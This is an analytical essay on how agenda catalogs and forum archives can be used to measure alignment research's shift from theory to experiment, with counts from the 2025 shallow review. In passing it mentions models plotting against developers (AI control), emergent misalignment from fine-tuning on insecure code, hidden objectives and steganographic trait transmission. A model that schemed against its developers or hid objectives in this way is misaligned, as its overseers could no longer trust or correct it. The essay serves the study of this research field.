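# Agenda Catalogs and Forum Data as Evidence of How Alignment Research Changed

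## What are these records, and what could they measure?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and in particular to prevent disasters from systems far more capable than their makers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, describe it as work on developing machine intelligence so that it achieves desirable outcomes and avoids adverse ones. The field is young. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) recalled that in 2014 it consisted of pretty much just the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff worked mostly with philosophical argument and mathematics. Many alignment researchers now run experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

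People in the field often describe this period as a move from theory to experiment. As evidence, they tend to cite lists of who is working on what and the archives of two web forums, because both are public and dated. How good this evidence is depends first on what one counts.

### Conceptual and empirical work

Conceptual work is research that proceeds mainly by argument, definition or proof, without experiments on trained AI systems. For example, in a 2019 paper on "learned optimization", Evan Hubinger and colleagues reasoned through what could go wrong if training produced a system that pursued different goals from the ones its makers had trained it for.

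In empirical work, researchers train, test, probe or modify actual AI systems and report what happened. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained finished language models a little further on examples of insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned.

Carlsmith uses both papers as examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, but sorts research by how other people can check it. Research they can check with experiments or formal methods belongs with "normal science", while research they can check only by thinking and arguing about it is conceptual. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

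The two definitions classify most papers the same way, but they can give different results for mathematical work. Researchers on the agenda "Asymptotic guarantees", listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, try to prove that a safety process with enough data, training time and network capacity will in the limit meet some specification. The proofs concern neural networks but don't require training one, so by method this is conceptual work. Carlsmith puts mathematics with normal science, since people are good at telling whether a proof is correct. Yet the conceptual examples in the same essay include several attempts to formalize an idea mathematically, such as a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning under logical uncertainty. This is probably because a reader can check the theorem but has no comparable way to check whether the formal definition captures the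 original concern.

Toy experiments pose the opposite problem. A researcher may deliberately build a small model that misbehaves to illustrate a worry that began as an argument. The work is empirical in method, since someone trained a system and reported the result, but much of the paper's force may still come from the argument. A reader who already rejected that argument might learn little from the demonstration.

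Some research is hard to class as conceptual or empirical, and people draw the line in different places. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked adamShimi where to put software experiments that test ideas outside present-day machine learning. adamShimi answered that the split applies to pieces of research, never to researchers, so the experimental part of such a project is "applied" (adamShimi's word for roughly the empirical side) and the rest is conceptual. In the same exchange, adamShimi classed a post by Steven Byrnes on how the human brain acquires values as applied because it adapts an existing field, neuroscience. If the split were defined by method, the post would be conceptual, since it involves no trained AI system. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research, while granting that in current practice it is closely tied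 to experiments. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected to the whole contrast, arguing that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. The reader's example was a search for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, which had turned up very different published numbers.

The distinction is still useful because most work falls clearly on one side. But two people who label the same thousand posts under different definitions will get different proportions, and they will disagree most about mathematics, which is a large part of what people call "theory."

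An agenda can keep its name while its method changes over time. Carlsmith notes that as AI systems improved, researchers became able to test hypotheses that had come out of more theoretical discussions. AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, began in 2018 as a proposal on paper, and researchers can now run such debates with real models. Anyone tracking the mix therefore has to label the work done in a given year rather than the topic.

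### Two kinds of record

An agenda catalog is a list or map of research agendas, usually compiled by members of the community. The compiler reads around the field, uses judgment to group what they find, and writes a short entry for each group. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the latest in an annual series, treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organizations, linked by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

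Compilers make these lists for practical reasons. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 installment, argues that nobcan allocate resources well without knowing how they are allocated now, and that most existing maps were too old to help. People in the field lacked common knowledge of who was doing what, and of which projects had died or merely changed names. The review also aims to help newcomers find their way and readers find the right person to ask. Kirchner and colleagues also complained that the catalogs available by 2022 left out relevant sources, were not kept up to date, and were hard for a computer to read. A compiler with these practical aims is free to redraw the categories every year, and probably should if the field has changed, but redrawn categories make trends much harder to measure.

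Forum data accumulate as people post, without anyone compiling them. LessWrong is a public discussion forum founded in 2009 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It describes itself as a community "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making", and much alignment writing has appeared there alongside posts on other subjects. The same team built the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for alignment research. Habryka (2018) reported in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the site opened on 29 October 2018 after a two-month open beta, and that one aim was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical research. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it superseded the Agent Foundations Forum of about 2015, named after a mostly mathematical line of work on what it is to be an agent.

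Anyone can register and write on LessWrong, but access to the AI Alignment Forum is more restricted. In 2018 the Alignment Forum described itself as a place for discussion among the "50-100 people working in the field". By August 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review, and working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify for membership. Members could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' post counts together counts Alignment Forum posts twice.

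Each post has a date, topic labels (tags), and a score from readers' votes (karma), which together provide most of what a rough history of a field needs. These records matter because the forums carried original research as well as discussion of work published elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues found that a substantial part of alignment research reached its readers through the Alignment Forum, alongside preprints and conference papers. The site's operators hoped it would become "the archive and library of the field".

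Meanwhile, participants were reporting the shift from experience. In 2021 adamShimi wrote that applied research had "completely dwarfed its conceptual counterpart" in researchers, publications and prestige. The 2023 shallow review remarked that the live agendas had "changed completely" over five years. Morgan S's *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026), a post marking the tenth anniversary of Paul Christiano's essay of the same name, calls AI safety "increasingly-empirical" and names Christiano's essay as one of the field's foundational texts. These are informed impressions, but adamShimi gave no counts and combined three different quantities in a single claim.

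### Five things "the mix" can mean

A field's methodological mix is how much of its work is conceptual and how much is empirical at a given time. Measuring the mix requires choosing a unit to count, and at least five units are in use.

The fraction of research agendas that are conceptual is the easiest figure to get from a catalog and perhaps the easiest to misread, because every agenda counts as one whatever its size. The 2023 shallow review has one entry for "prosaic alignment", the standard ways of training models to behave well, with an estimated 1,000 or so full-time equivalents (FTEs; one FTE is one person's full-time work). It has another for research on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, with an estimated one FTE.

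**Outputs.** Papers and posts are easier to count than people, and they have dates. But a post written in an afternoon counts as one output, as does a paper that took a team a year. If conceptual work is quicker to write up, its share of outputs will exceed its share of the labor.

**People.** Headcounts come closest to what most readers picture when they hear that a field has "moved", but they are imprecise. The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents work on weak-to-strong generalization (using weaker models to supervise stronger ones). People looking at the same community can also reach different totals because they disagree about what counts as alignment work. The post *PSA* argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and named as exceptions one research center,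 parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter who also counted interpretability, the supervision of strong models and the study of how training generalizes arrived at "a few hundred people".

Funding shows what employers and donors are willing to back. Experiments on large models need computing power, while a proof mostly needs salaries, so empirical research's share of money could be well above its share of people even if nobody preferred one kind of research to the other. The figures are also patchy. The 2023 shallow review lists Redwood Research's budget of $5.3 million under two separate entries, each noting that the sum is for the whole organization, so adding up the column would count it twice.

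**Readers' attention.** Karma and comments reflect what people on a forum noticed and liked. Attention can shift without any change in what researchers do, and research can change without a shift in attention. In a survey by the Alignment Forum's operators during the open beta, 34 early users rated from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New theory-oriented research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. These ratings measure what those users wanted to read, not how much of either kind of research was being produced.

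A claim such as "alignment has become mostly empirical" could be true when measured by funding and false when measured by number of agendas in the same year. If the claim doesn't specify the unit, it is hard to know what evidence would count against it.

### A falling share with nothing lost

Suppose a field produces 40 pieces of research one year, 20 of them conceptual, and 200 pieces some years later, again with 20 conceptual. The conceptual share has dropped from 50% to 10%, but the amount of conceptual work has not changed.

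The arithmetic is simple. If C is the number of conceptual pieces and E the number of empirical ones, the conceptual share is C / (C + E). It falls whenever E grows by a larger factor than C, whatever C itself does. The same drop to 10% fits quite different histories, as these invented numbers show:

| | Conceptual pieces | Empirical pieces | Conceptual share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier year | 20 | 20 | 50% |
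| Later year, conceptual work steady | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Later year, conceptual work doubled | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Later year, conceptual work halved | 10 | 90 | 10% |

People who regret the decline of theory usually mean, or fear, the case in the last row. People who say that theory is now one of many kinds of work may mean either of the two rows above it. Telling the rows apart requires the count itself, not just a percentage.

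If the count stays steady at 20 pieces, the later 20 might come from the researchers who wrote the first 20, or from newcomers who took over after those researchers had all switched to experiments. Only a record that follows individuals could distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters to anyone who takes "the field moved" to mean that people changed their minds.

### Two ways a record can mislead

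Selection bias is the distortion that occurs when some kinds of work are more likely than others to enter the record. Online restaurant reviews have a similar bias because diners who loved or hated the meal write most of them, so those who found it fine are underrepresented.

Catalog makers are fairly open about the limits of their coverage. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* says that it tries to include early-stage work that is hard to understand, but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the sort one can already write a paper about. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, written by a postdoctoral researcher, warns that it is probably biased toward the areas its author knew best. Forum data is also selective, because members and submissions are vetted. According to adamShimi, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never accepted conceptual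 alignment research, which gave the people producing it more reason to post on a forum.

A filter that stays the same every year will distort each year's share but may leave the direction of change roughly right, whereas a change in the filter can produce a trend by itself. In August 2021 the Alignment Forum began letting non-members submit posts directly and get a decision within three days, so its posts from before and after that month did not pass through quite the same filter.

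A list of live agendas is subject to survivorship bias when someone uses it to reconstruct the past, because it leaves out work that ended before the list was made. For example, a line of work that people gave up in 2019 will be missing from a list of what was active in 2023. Forum archives are less affected, since a post normally stays up with its original date after its author has moved on to something else. The 2025 shallow review partly makes up for the problem with a section called "Graveyard", which lists agendas its compilers know to be inactive.

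## How were the agenda catalogs compiled?

The catalogs people usually cite come from five projects: a series of guides for donors, a paper comparing safety plans, two overviews by people who were partly teaching themselves the field, and the annual shallow reviews. None of the compilers set out to measure a trend. They also listed different things, so totals from different catalogs can't be compared directly.

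### Donor guides and early overviews

From 2016 to 2021, a writer who posts as Larks published a yearly literature review and charity comparison for people considering donating to AI safety. Larks compared the job to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to the work of a securities analyst. Larks reviewed the field by organization, reading what each one had put out over twelve months, judging it, and comparing it with the organization's budget. Larks also divided each organization's cash by its planned spending for the next year to estimate roughly how urgently it needed money. One reader of the *2016 ai risk literature review and charity comparison* thought it would also help anyone who just wanted an overview of research papers from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

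Most of the information was public, though Larks also emailed the organizations a few simple questions and sent many of them drafts of their own sections. In the 2021 edition, Larks tagged the papers discussed with topics from a list of 21, such as AgentFoundations, Interpretability and Policy. Larks chose the tags informally and selected the papers with donors in mind. A tally of the tags would undercount big academic groups, whatever kind of work they did, because Larks could not cover everything they published. For example, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a large academic group at Berkeley, published far more than Larks could cover, so their section included only a sample of the most interesting pieces. A small group with a single report would have had complete coverage.

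Larks acknowledged other limits. In the 2021 review, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization discussed. Gathering material was taking time away from analysis, and Larks hoped to find a research assistant. More and more of the best work was also happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where donors could do little, so a guide to giving was becoming a less natural way to survey the field.

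Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, listed plans instead of organizations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which grew out of an Alignment Forum post, compares complete plans for building a safe system with machine learning. Each plan combines a way of training the system with a way of keeping it safe. In one, developers train a system by trial and error in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, then use transparency tools to check the trained system for deception.

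Hubinger put four questions to every proposal:

- Would people want a system that really pursued the training objective? (outer alignment)
- Will training in fact produce a system that pursues it? (inner alignment)
- Could a leading developer afford the training without giving up its lead? (training competitiveness)
- Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for? (performance competitiveness)

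Hubinger's list of eleven proposals was a personal selection of "current leading candidates". Hubinger said it was incomplete and warned that the inventors of each proposal might not endorse the version presented. Five of the eleven are variants of amplification, in which a model learns from a human who can consult the model while answering questions. That count reflects how finely Hubinger divided one idea and is not a measure of how many people worked on it. Hubinger also excluded any search for a fundamentally different way of building AI, which left out some of the most theoretical work of the time.

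Neel Nanda's late-2021 overview of the alignment landscape began as a capstone project for a course called the AGI Safety Fellowship. Nanda had spent the previous year trying to get into alignment and had found the field confusing. The overview sorts research into five broad types by motive. For example, one type starts from a specific story of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and another starts from a plan for building safe AI. The full project took about 70 hours and drew on feedback from more than 30 people.

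A reader asked Nanda how researchers and money were divided among the types. Nanda answered that the split was certainly uneven but hard to state precisely, and expected others to find the categories "reasonable but controversial". The overview therefore lists categories without the sizes needed to measure the mix of methods.

The next catalog, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), did give sizes. They tried to provide a good account of who was doing what, which they thought didn't exist. They spent about 75 hours on it. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of the text, mostly while taking part in SERI MATS, a mentoring program for new alignment researchers.

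Larsen and Lifland's summary table has 24 rows, each with a problem, a current approach and a rough scale. One row covers DeepMind, with an estimated 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams, and another covers "externalized reasoning oversight", which they estimated at about one person's summer project. Several cells end in question marks, including the problems listed for Anthropic and Redwood Research. The people described hadn't endorsed the descriptions. Larsen and Lifland included only a few academics because they didn't know most of the academic work. The length of each summary also depended on how much they knew about the approach, so it doesn't indicate importance.

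Larsen and Lifland expected mistakes and counted on readers to correct them. They revised at least two entries in response to comments, rewriting the one on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented and updating the one on the Center on Long-Term Risk. They also gave an opinion on almost every approach. Larsen, for instance, put the chance that logic, mathematics or decision theory would end up useful for alignment below 10%. Larsen kept such opinions separate from the descriptions, but the opinions probably influenced which work seemed worth many hours of reading.

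### The shallow reviews of 2023 and 2024

The shallow reviews come from Arb, a research firm founded by Gavin Leech. Leech's CV lists an annual review of AI safety from 2023 onward. The 2025 edition also appears on Tomáš Gavenčiak's LessWrong profile, so he is probably a co-author.

Gavin Leech wrote that the 2023 edition, unlike "the late Larks reviews", was not mainly meant to direct donations. It included any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently been working on. Leech guessed that it was a couple of months out of date and attributed the lag to not going to parties. Entries relied on public documents or private correspondence where possible, but more than ten claims are still likely to be inaccurate.

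Leech had planned a catalog of alignment research in the strict sense. People objected that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, so Leech widened the subject to technical AI safety. Both examples are empirical, so the field probably looks less conceptual in that year's catalog than it would have under the original definition.

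Leech left out governance research and secret projects, and did not search for the "notable amount" of work by ordinary labs and academics who don't call what they do alignment. Each entry had a standard set of fields: a one-sentence summary, a theory of how the work would reduce risk, some names, an estimate of FTEs, outputs, critiques, funders and resources. Another field listed five criteria for trusting an organization, which Leech left unscored as a reminder of how little people in alignment know about one another. Many of the other fields also contain question marks.

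*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from the previous year's list, and its team spent about an hour on each entry. They added agendas by searching the proceedings of machine-learning conferences and arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by karma and novelty. They decided what to include by "vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them.

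Because of the karma step, this catalog is not independent of the forum. If readers' votes helped decide which posts the compilers looked at, a shift in readers' taste could show up in both, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems. The compilers tried to reduce this dependence with the wider search, but said it was hard to find all the people who don't post on LessWrong now that parts of AI safety had become mainstream. They gave the example of a paper from a computational linguistics conference that cited only the leading AI companies.

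The 2024 edition also has two fields that the 2023 entries lack, which record how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant to handle and its broad approach. The second field became the approach label in the 2025 edition. One commenter thought the compilers shouldn't publish the review because its length would mislead people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The compilers disagreed, but they told readers to treat it as "an exercise in quantity".

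### How the 2025 edition came together

By 2025 the compilers' method was closer to a systematic search. The work covered 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it and also funds many of the listed agendas.

The team first collected links by hand through the year. At around 300 links, about as many as the whole 2024 edition contained, they decided to automate part of the job. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the material came from these places:

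- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract;
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers;
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under "AI";
- newsletters and link collections by four people who follow the field;
- a year of Twitter, searched ad hoc, and several conference and workshop pages.

Elsewhere on the same page, the compilers say they searched arXiv for the single word "alignment" and then had to remove papers about sequences that had nothing to do with AI. That search would be broader than one for the three phrases. Anyone who wants to repeat the arXiv search would have to check the code, which the team published along with the candidate links.

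A language model then filtered the links for relevance and assigned each remaining one to an agenda and an area. The compilers found "systematic omissions" in the results, so they went through the links by hand and reclassified them. They call this a full manual pass, but it covered links that had already passed the model's filter. They describe the filter as conservative, presumably meaning that it kept doubtful cases. Even so, the compilers may never have seen papers that the model wrongly removed.

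The team drew up the categories by hand, starting from the 2024 list, their own expertise and the first batch of papers. They also tried automatic clustering and asked a language model to revise the categories to fit the papers, but neither gave good results. The team then divided the roughly 70 agendas among its members, who split and merged many of them as they worked. When an agenda seemed to have produced nothing that year, the team usually asked someone involved in it whether they had overlooked any work.

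*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* took about two hours per entry, and its compilers say they specialize in almost none of the work it covers. At that rate, its seventy entries took about 140 hours, nearly twice as long as Larsen and Lifland spent on their whole document. Two hours is still too short to cover the largest entries in depth. "Various Redteams", on deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, lists 57 outputs, so two hours would allow about two minutes for each.

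Ten friends in AI safety read the draft, which was about 80 pages long. The team then edited it and asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. It is unclear how many replied. The acknowledgments list 34 people, but for literature, advice and other help as well as feedback.

The compilers' totals don't match. In one place they count more than 2,000 links in the raw scrape, of which they included about 700. Elsewhere they report over 3,000 links scraped, 3,300 candidates collected and about 800 links in the finished review. They also added many links by hand, which might explain the gap between 700 and 800, though they don't say so. They included between about a fifth and two-fifths of the candidates, depending on which figures are used.

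Several links can point to the same piece of research, so the number of links can exceed the number of distinct works. Work can appear under several agendas by design, and some repetition looks accidental. The 57 outputs in "Various Redteams" include two titles that appear twice, Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" and the auditing tool Petri.

A bigger problem for tracking growth is that the compilers' search effort changed. They count about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explain the rise by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360 with no change in method, so most of the 2025 increase probably comes from the harder search. Readers could easily mistake work of a kind that the 2024 team would have missed for work that is new to the field.

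### Errors, corrections and omissions

The most striking known error concerned AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. After the 2025 review came out, a commenter writing on the company's behalf reported that all three outputs in its entry had invented titles, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't seem to exist and had an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had written text whose errors reviewers had missed, and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

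The entry now has the three real titles, and the invented critique is gone. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves, but had used language models to extract details from the links and format the final text. They said they had watched the results closely. One of those two steps probably introduced the mistake. It had little effect on a simple count, since the three false titles corresponded to three real outputs. It would matter more to someone who classified outputs by title, or who used the number of published critiques as a sign of how contested an agenda was.

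Readers also corrected the 2024 edition, and one correction restored a whole agenda. The 2023 review had an entry for Steven Byrnes's research on human social instincts, the agenda with an estimated one FTE, but the first version of the 2024 review did not. Byrnes pointed this out in a comment, and one of the compilers put the section back. Without his comment, a comparison of the two editions would have made an active agenda look as if it had ended.

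Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, suggested several corrections to one entry. The compilers had estimated 1 to 10 FTEs, and Altair put the figure at 2. They had also labeled the work as aimed at the worst case, and Altair said it was definitely not. Such estimates and labels are the compilers' best guesses, and they are most reliable where someone who works on the agenda has read the entry.

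Because each edition starts from the previous one, mistakes can also carry over. In 2024 a reader pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI, listed as a critique of an agenda called guaranteed safe AI, was a summary of it. The 2023 edition had contained the same error, and the reader had copied the complaint from the discussion of that edition.

Other disputes had no clear right answer. One reader was surprised that OpenAI's Superalignment work was treated as continuing in 2024, after the company had dissolved the team. The compiler who replied thought the agenda had continued, at OpenAI and elsewhere, without its flagship team. Both could be right, because the reader was judging by the team and the compiler by the agenda.

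All of these corrections came from LessWrong readers who commented. A researcher who never visits the site would be less likely to spot a missing entry. The 2025 compilers warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance". Likewise, an agenda's absence from the list is a poor reason to conclude that nobody is pursuing it.

The compilers expect the field to eventually outgrow a list made by hand, even with help from language models. In the discussion of the 2025 edition, one of them said they were thinking of making the review real-time rather than annual. Neither a live version nor a fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2024 and 2025 editions both came out in December, so a 2026 edition would not yet be late. Leech's CV still listed the series as ongoing in July.

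## What mix of methods does the 2025 review show?

The 2025 shallow review is detailed enough to count agendas, outputs and people. It doesn't separate conceptual from empirical work, but much of the conceptual work is in its "Theory" section. That section has about 12% of the agendas, 8% of the outputs and perhaps 1% of the people. Other reasonable definitions change these figures considerably, but the share of agendas is still the largest and the share of people the smallest.

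### The seven sections

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* opens with a section on the large AI companies and then sorts research agendas into seven sections. The counts below exclude the company section because many of its 54 outputs appear again under the agendas.

| Section | What the researchers mainly do | Agendas | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-box safety | Shape and monitor how current models behave | 25 | 222 | 811–1,415+ |
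| White-box safety | Study what happens inside models (interpretability) | 14 | 202 | 384–934 |
| Evals | Test what models can do and how they misbehave | 12 | 183 | 361–690+ |
| Theory | Look for general principles that would also hold for future systems | 9 | 65 | 14–73 |
| Multi-agent first | Start from groups of AIs, people and institutions | 6 | 62 | 40–65 |
| Make AI solve it | Use AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems | 5 | 25 | 20–80 |
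| Safety by construction | Design systems that come with some assurance about their outputs | 3 | 13 | 12–115 |
| **Total** | | **74** | **772** | **1,642–3,372+** |

The FTE column adds up the compilers' estimates for each agenda. A plus sign means that at least one of those estimates is open-ended, such as "100+", and is counted at its minimum. The estimates are guesses, so the totals are much less precise than they look.

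The compilers report roughly 70 agendas and about 800 links. The total of 74 counts "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models until they behave better, as six agendas because the review lists it in six entries. Counting it as one agenda gives 69. Including the company section raises the number of outputs from 772 to 826. These choices make little difference to Theory's share, which is 12% or 13% of agendas and about 8% of outputs.

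### The approach labels

The compilers also gave agendas an approach label, their best guess at the main kind of work involved. They took the scheme from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The four labels and their definitions are:

- **engineering:** iterating over outputs, which in practice means changing a system and checking whether its outputs improve;
- **behavioral:** understanding how a system's outputs depend on its inputs;
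- **cognitive:** understanding the algorithms;
- **maths/philosophy:** providing concepts for the other approaches.

Some entries use the longer names "behaviorist science" and "cognitivist science". An agenda can have two labels. For example, the compilers label AI control as both engineering and behavioral. This research tries to get useful work out of a model that may be plotting against its developers.

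The four labels describe what researchers are trying to understand or build, whether or not they run experiments, so treating maths/philosophy as conceptual and the other three as empirical doesn't work. For example, the cognitive label covers both "Reverse engineering", whose researchers take trained networks apart to find the algorithms inside, and "Tiling agents", which is about how an AI system that rewrites itself could keep its goals. Work on tiling agents consists mostly of argument and proof.

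Arb Research labeled five of the nine Theory agendas cognitive, including "Agent foundations", the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimization mathematically. Alex Altair, a researcher named in that entry, wrote in *Agent foundations*, one of the entry's ten listed outputs, that it was "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant". Altair's daily work is highly conceptual and consists of reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems.

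Only two agendas in the Theory section are labeled maths/philosophy alone, and a third is labeled both maths/philosophy and cognitive. Counting the section's conceptual work by the maths/philosophy label would miss agent foundations entirely. It would find 17 outputs, or 22 with the third agenda, which is 2% to 3% of the review.

The labels are also outsiders' guesses, like the details that Altair corrected in the 2024 entry. The section heading is the better starting point for measuring conceptual work, though it needs checking too.

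### Three counts of the Theory section

These are the nine agendas in Theory:

| Agenda | Subject | Approach label | Outputs | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations | Mathematical definitions of agency and related ideas | cognitive | 10 | none given |
| Tiling agents | Keeping goals intact through self-modification | cognitive | 4 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Describing an AI's goals whatever hardware it runs on | maths/philosophy | 7 | 1–10 |
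| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | cognitive | 4 | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations that predict rare, extreme outputs | cognitive and maths/philosophy | 5 | 1–10 |
| Behavior alignment theory | Formal models of how powerful systems will behave | maths/philosophy | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to building AI that accepts correction | varies | 9 | 1–10 |
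| Natural abstractions | How minds form concepts and translate between them | cognitive | 10 | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | cognitive | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **65** | **14–73** |

The output counts differ slightly between the review's website and the post. *Natural abstractions*, the website's page for that agenda, lists eight outputs, while the post lists ten. With the lower figure, Theory's total would be 63, still 8% of the review.

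Theory's share of people, counted in FTEs, is harder to work out because the estimates are ranges. The share is smallest when every Theory agenda is at the bottom of its range and every other agenda is at the top. Theory then has 14 FTEs and the other agendas have 3,299, so its share is 0.4%. In the opposite case, the numbers are 73 and 1,628, and the share is 4.3%.

Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires dozens of guesses to be wrong in the directions that produce it. The geometric mean of each range gives a more central estimate, and is reasonable when the ends differ by a factor of ten. For a range of 1 to 10, it is about 3. By this method, theory has about 29 of roughly 2,200 FTEs, or 1.3%.

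| Unit | Theory | All seven sections | Theory's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agendas | 9 | 74 | 12% |
| Listed outputs | 65 | 772 | 8% |
| FTEs | 14–73 | 1,642–3,372+ | about 1% (0.4% to 4.3%) |

The compilers estimate more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" for iterative alignment alone, almost seven times the top of the range for all of Theory. They estimate over 100 each for capability evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make models misbehave).

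### Why the share shrinks

Theory makes up a smaller share of outputs than of agendas, mainly because a few empirical agendas are very large. The median Theory agenda has 7 outputs, close to the median of 9 for other agendas. But no Theory agenda has more than ten, while red-teaming has 57, sparse coding (a way of splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts) has 44, capability evaluations have 34 and reverse engineering has 33. Together these four have 168 outputs, more than two and a half times as many as all nine Theory agendas combined.

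Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) gives red-teaming and capability evaluations the same count in a section of twelve agendas. Splitting red-teaming by the kind of system under attack could easily have made it five agendas, with no change in the amount of work. Theory's count also depends on how agendas are divided. Two of its nine agendas are about corrigibility, and two more share a heading for work on how AI systems represent the world. Merging each pair would leave Theory with 7 agendas out of 72, or just under 10%.

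Theory's share drops from outputs to people for a different reason, because Theory has more listed outputs per person. The eight Theory agendas with FTE estimates have 55 listed outputs, or at least three for every four people even at the top of the estimated range. Iterative alignment has 43 listed outputs and more than 500 people, or at most one output for every dozen people.

The review doesn't show that the theorists worked harder, because it uses only public information and companies don't publish much of what their training teams do. The outputs also differ greatly in size. Each of the four listed under tiling agents has a single named author, while "Auditing language models for hidden objectives", an experiment listed under "Pragmatic interpretability", has 35.

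The size of the gap also depends on whether the comparison should include iterative alignment. Much of it is the ordinary work of making commercial models follow instructions, which some readers wouldn't call alignment research. Excluding iterative alignment's 500 people raises the upper bound on Theory's share of FTEs from 4.3% to 6.1%, which is still a small minority. Excluding iterative alignment's 43 outputs raises Theory's share of outputs from 8.4% to 8.9%.

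### Repeats and misplaced work

At least three of Theory's 65 outputs also appear in other sections. One of them, a sketch of a safety argument based on debate, is listed under asymptotic guarantees, "Debate" and an agenda within iterative alignment. Repeats are common elsewhere too, such as a paper on how models pass traits to one another through hidden signals in data, which appears under emergent misalignment, model psychopathology and steganography.

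Removing the repeats would change Theory's share only a little. Even if 100 of the 707 outputs outside Theory were repeats and none of Theory's were, removing them would raise Theory's share to just 9.7%.

Misplaced work is a bigger problem. Some of the outputs listed under Theory are not conceptual research. The natural abstractions entry includes "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which compares the internal representations of trained models, and the agent foundations entry includes a retrospective on a fellowship program. There is probably more conceptual research outside Theory than non-conceptual work inside it, because the rest of the review is more than ten times the size of Theory and contains many essays.

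A count by section misses some essays. Almost anyone would count capability evaluations as an empirical agenda, but its 34 outputs include Ryan Greenblatt's "Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?" and at least four other pieces that, judging by their titles, make an argument. They also include a funder's call for proposals and two titles that appear twice. "Model specs and constitutions", on the written rules that companies train models to follow, includes an essay by Joe Carlsmith on giving AIs safe motivations.

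### A wider definition

A wider count of conceptual work should include three other parts of the review: Debate (one agenda within Make AI solve it), Safety by construction and Multi-agent first. Some researchers in Safety by construction want AI systems whose outputs come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. Others want to build an AI that models the world without pursuing goals. Safety by construction also includes Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts. Multi-agent first includes game theory, proposals to align AI with social norms or contracts, and arguments that a single AI system is the wrong thing to align.

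Adding each group in turn gives the following totals. The last column uses the central estimate for people.

| What counts as conceptual | Agendas | Share of agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theory only | 9 | 12% | 65 | 8% | 1% |
| Plus Debate | 10 | 14% | 71 | 9% | 1% |
| Plus Safety by construction | 13 | 18% | 84 | 11% | 3% |
| Plus Multi-agent first | 19 | 26% | 146 | 19% | 5% |

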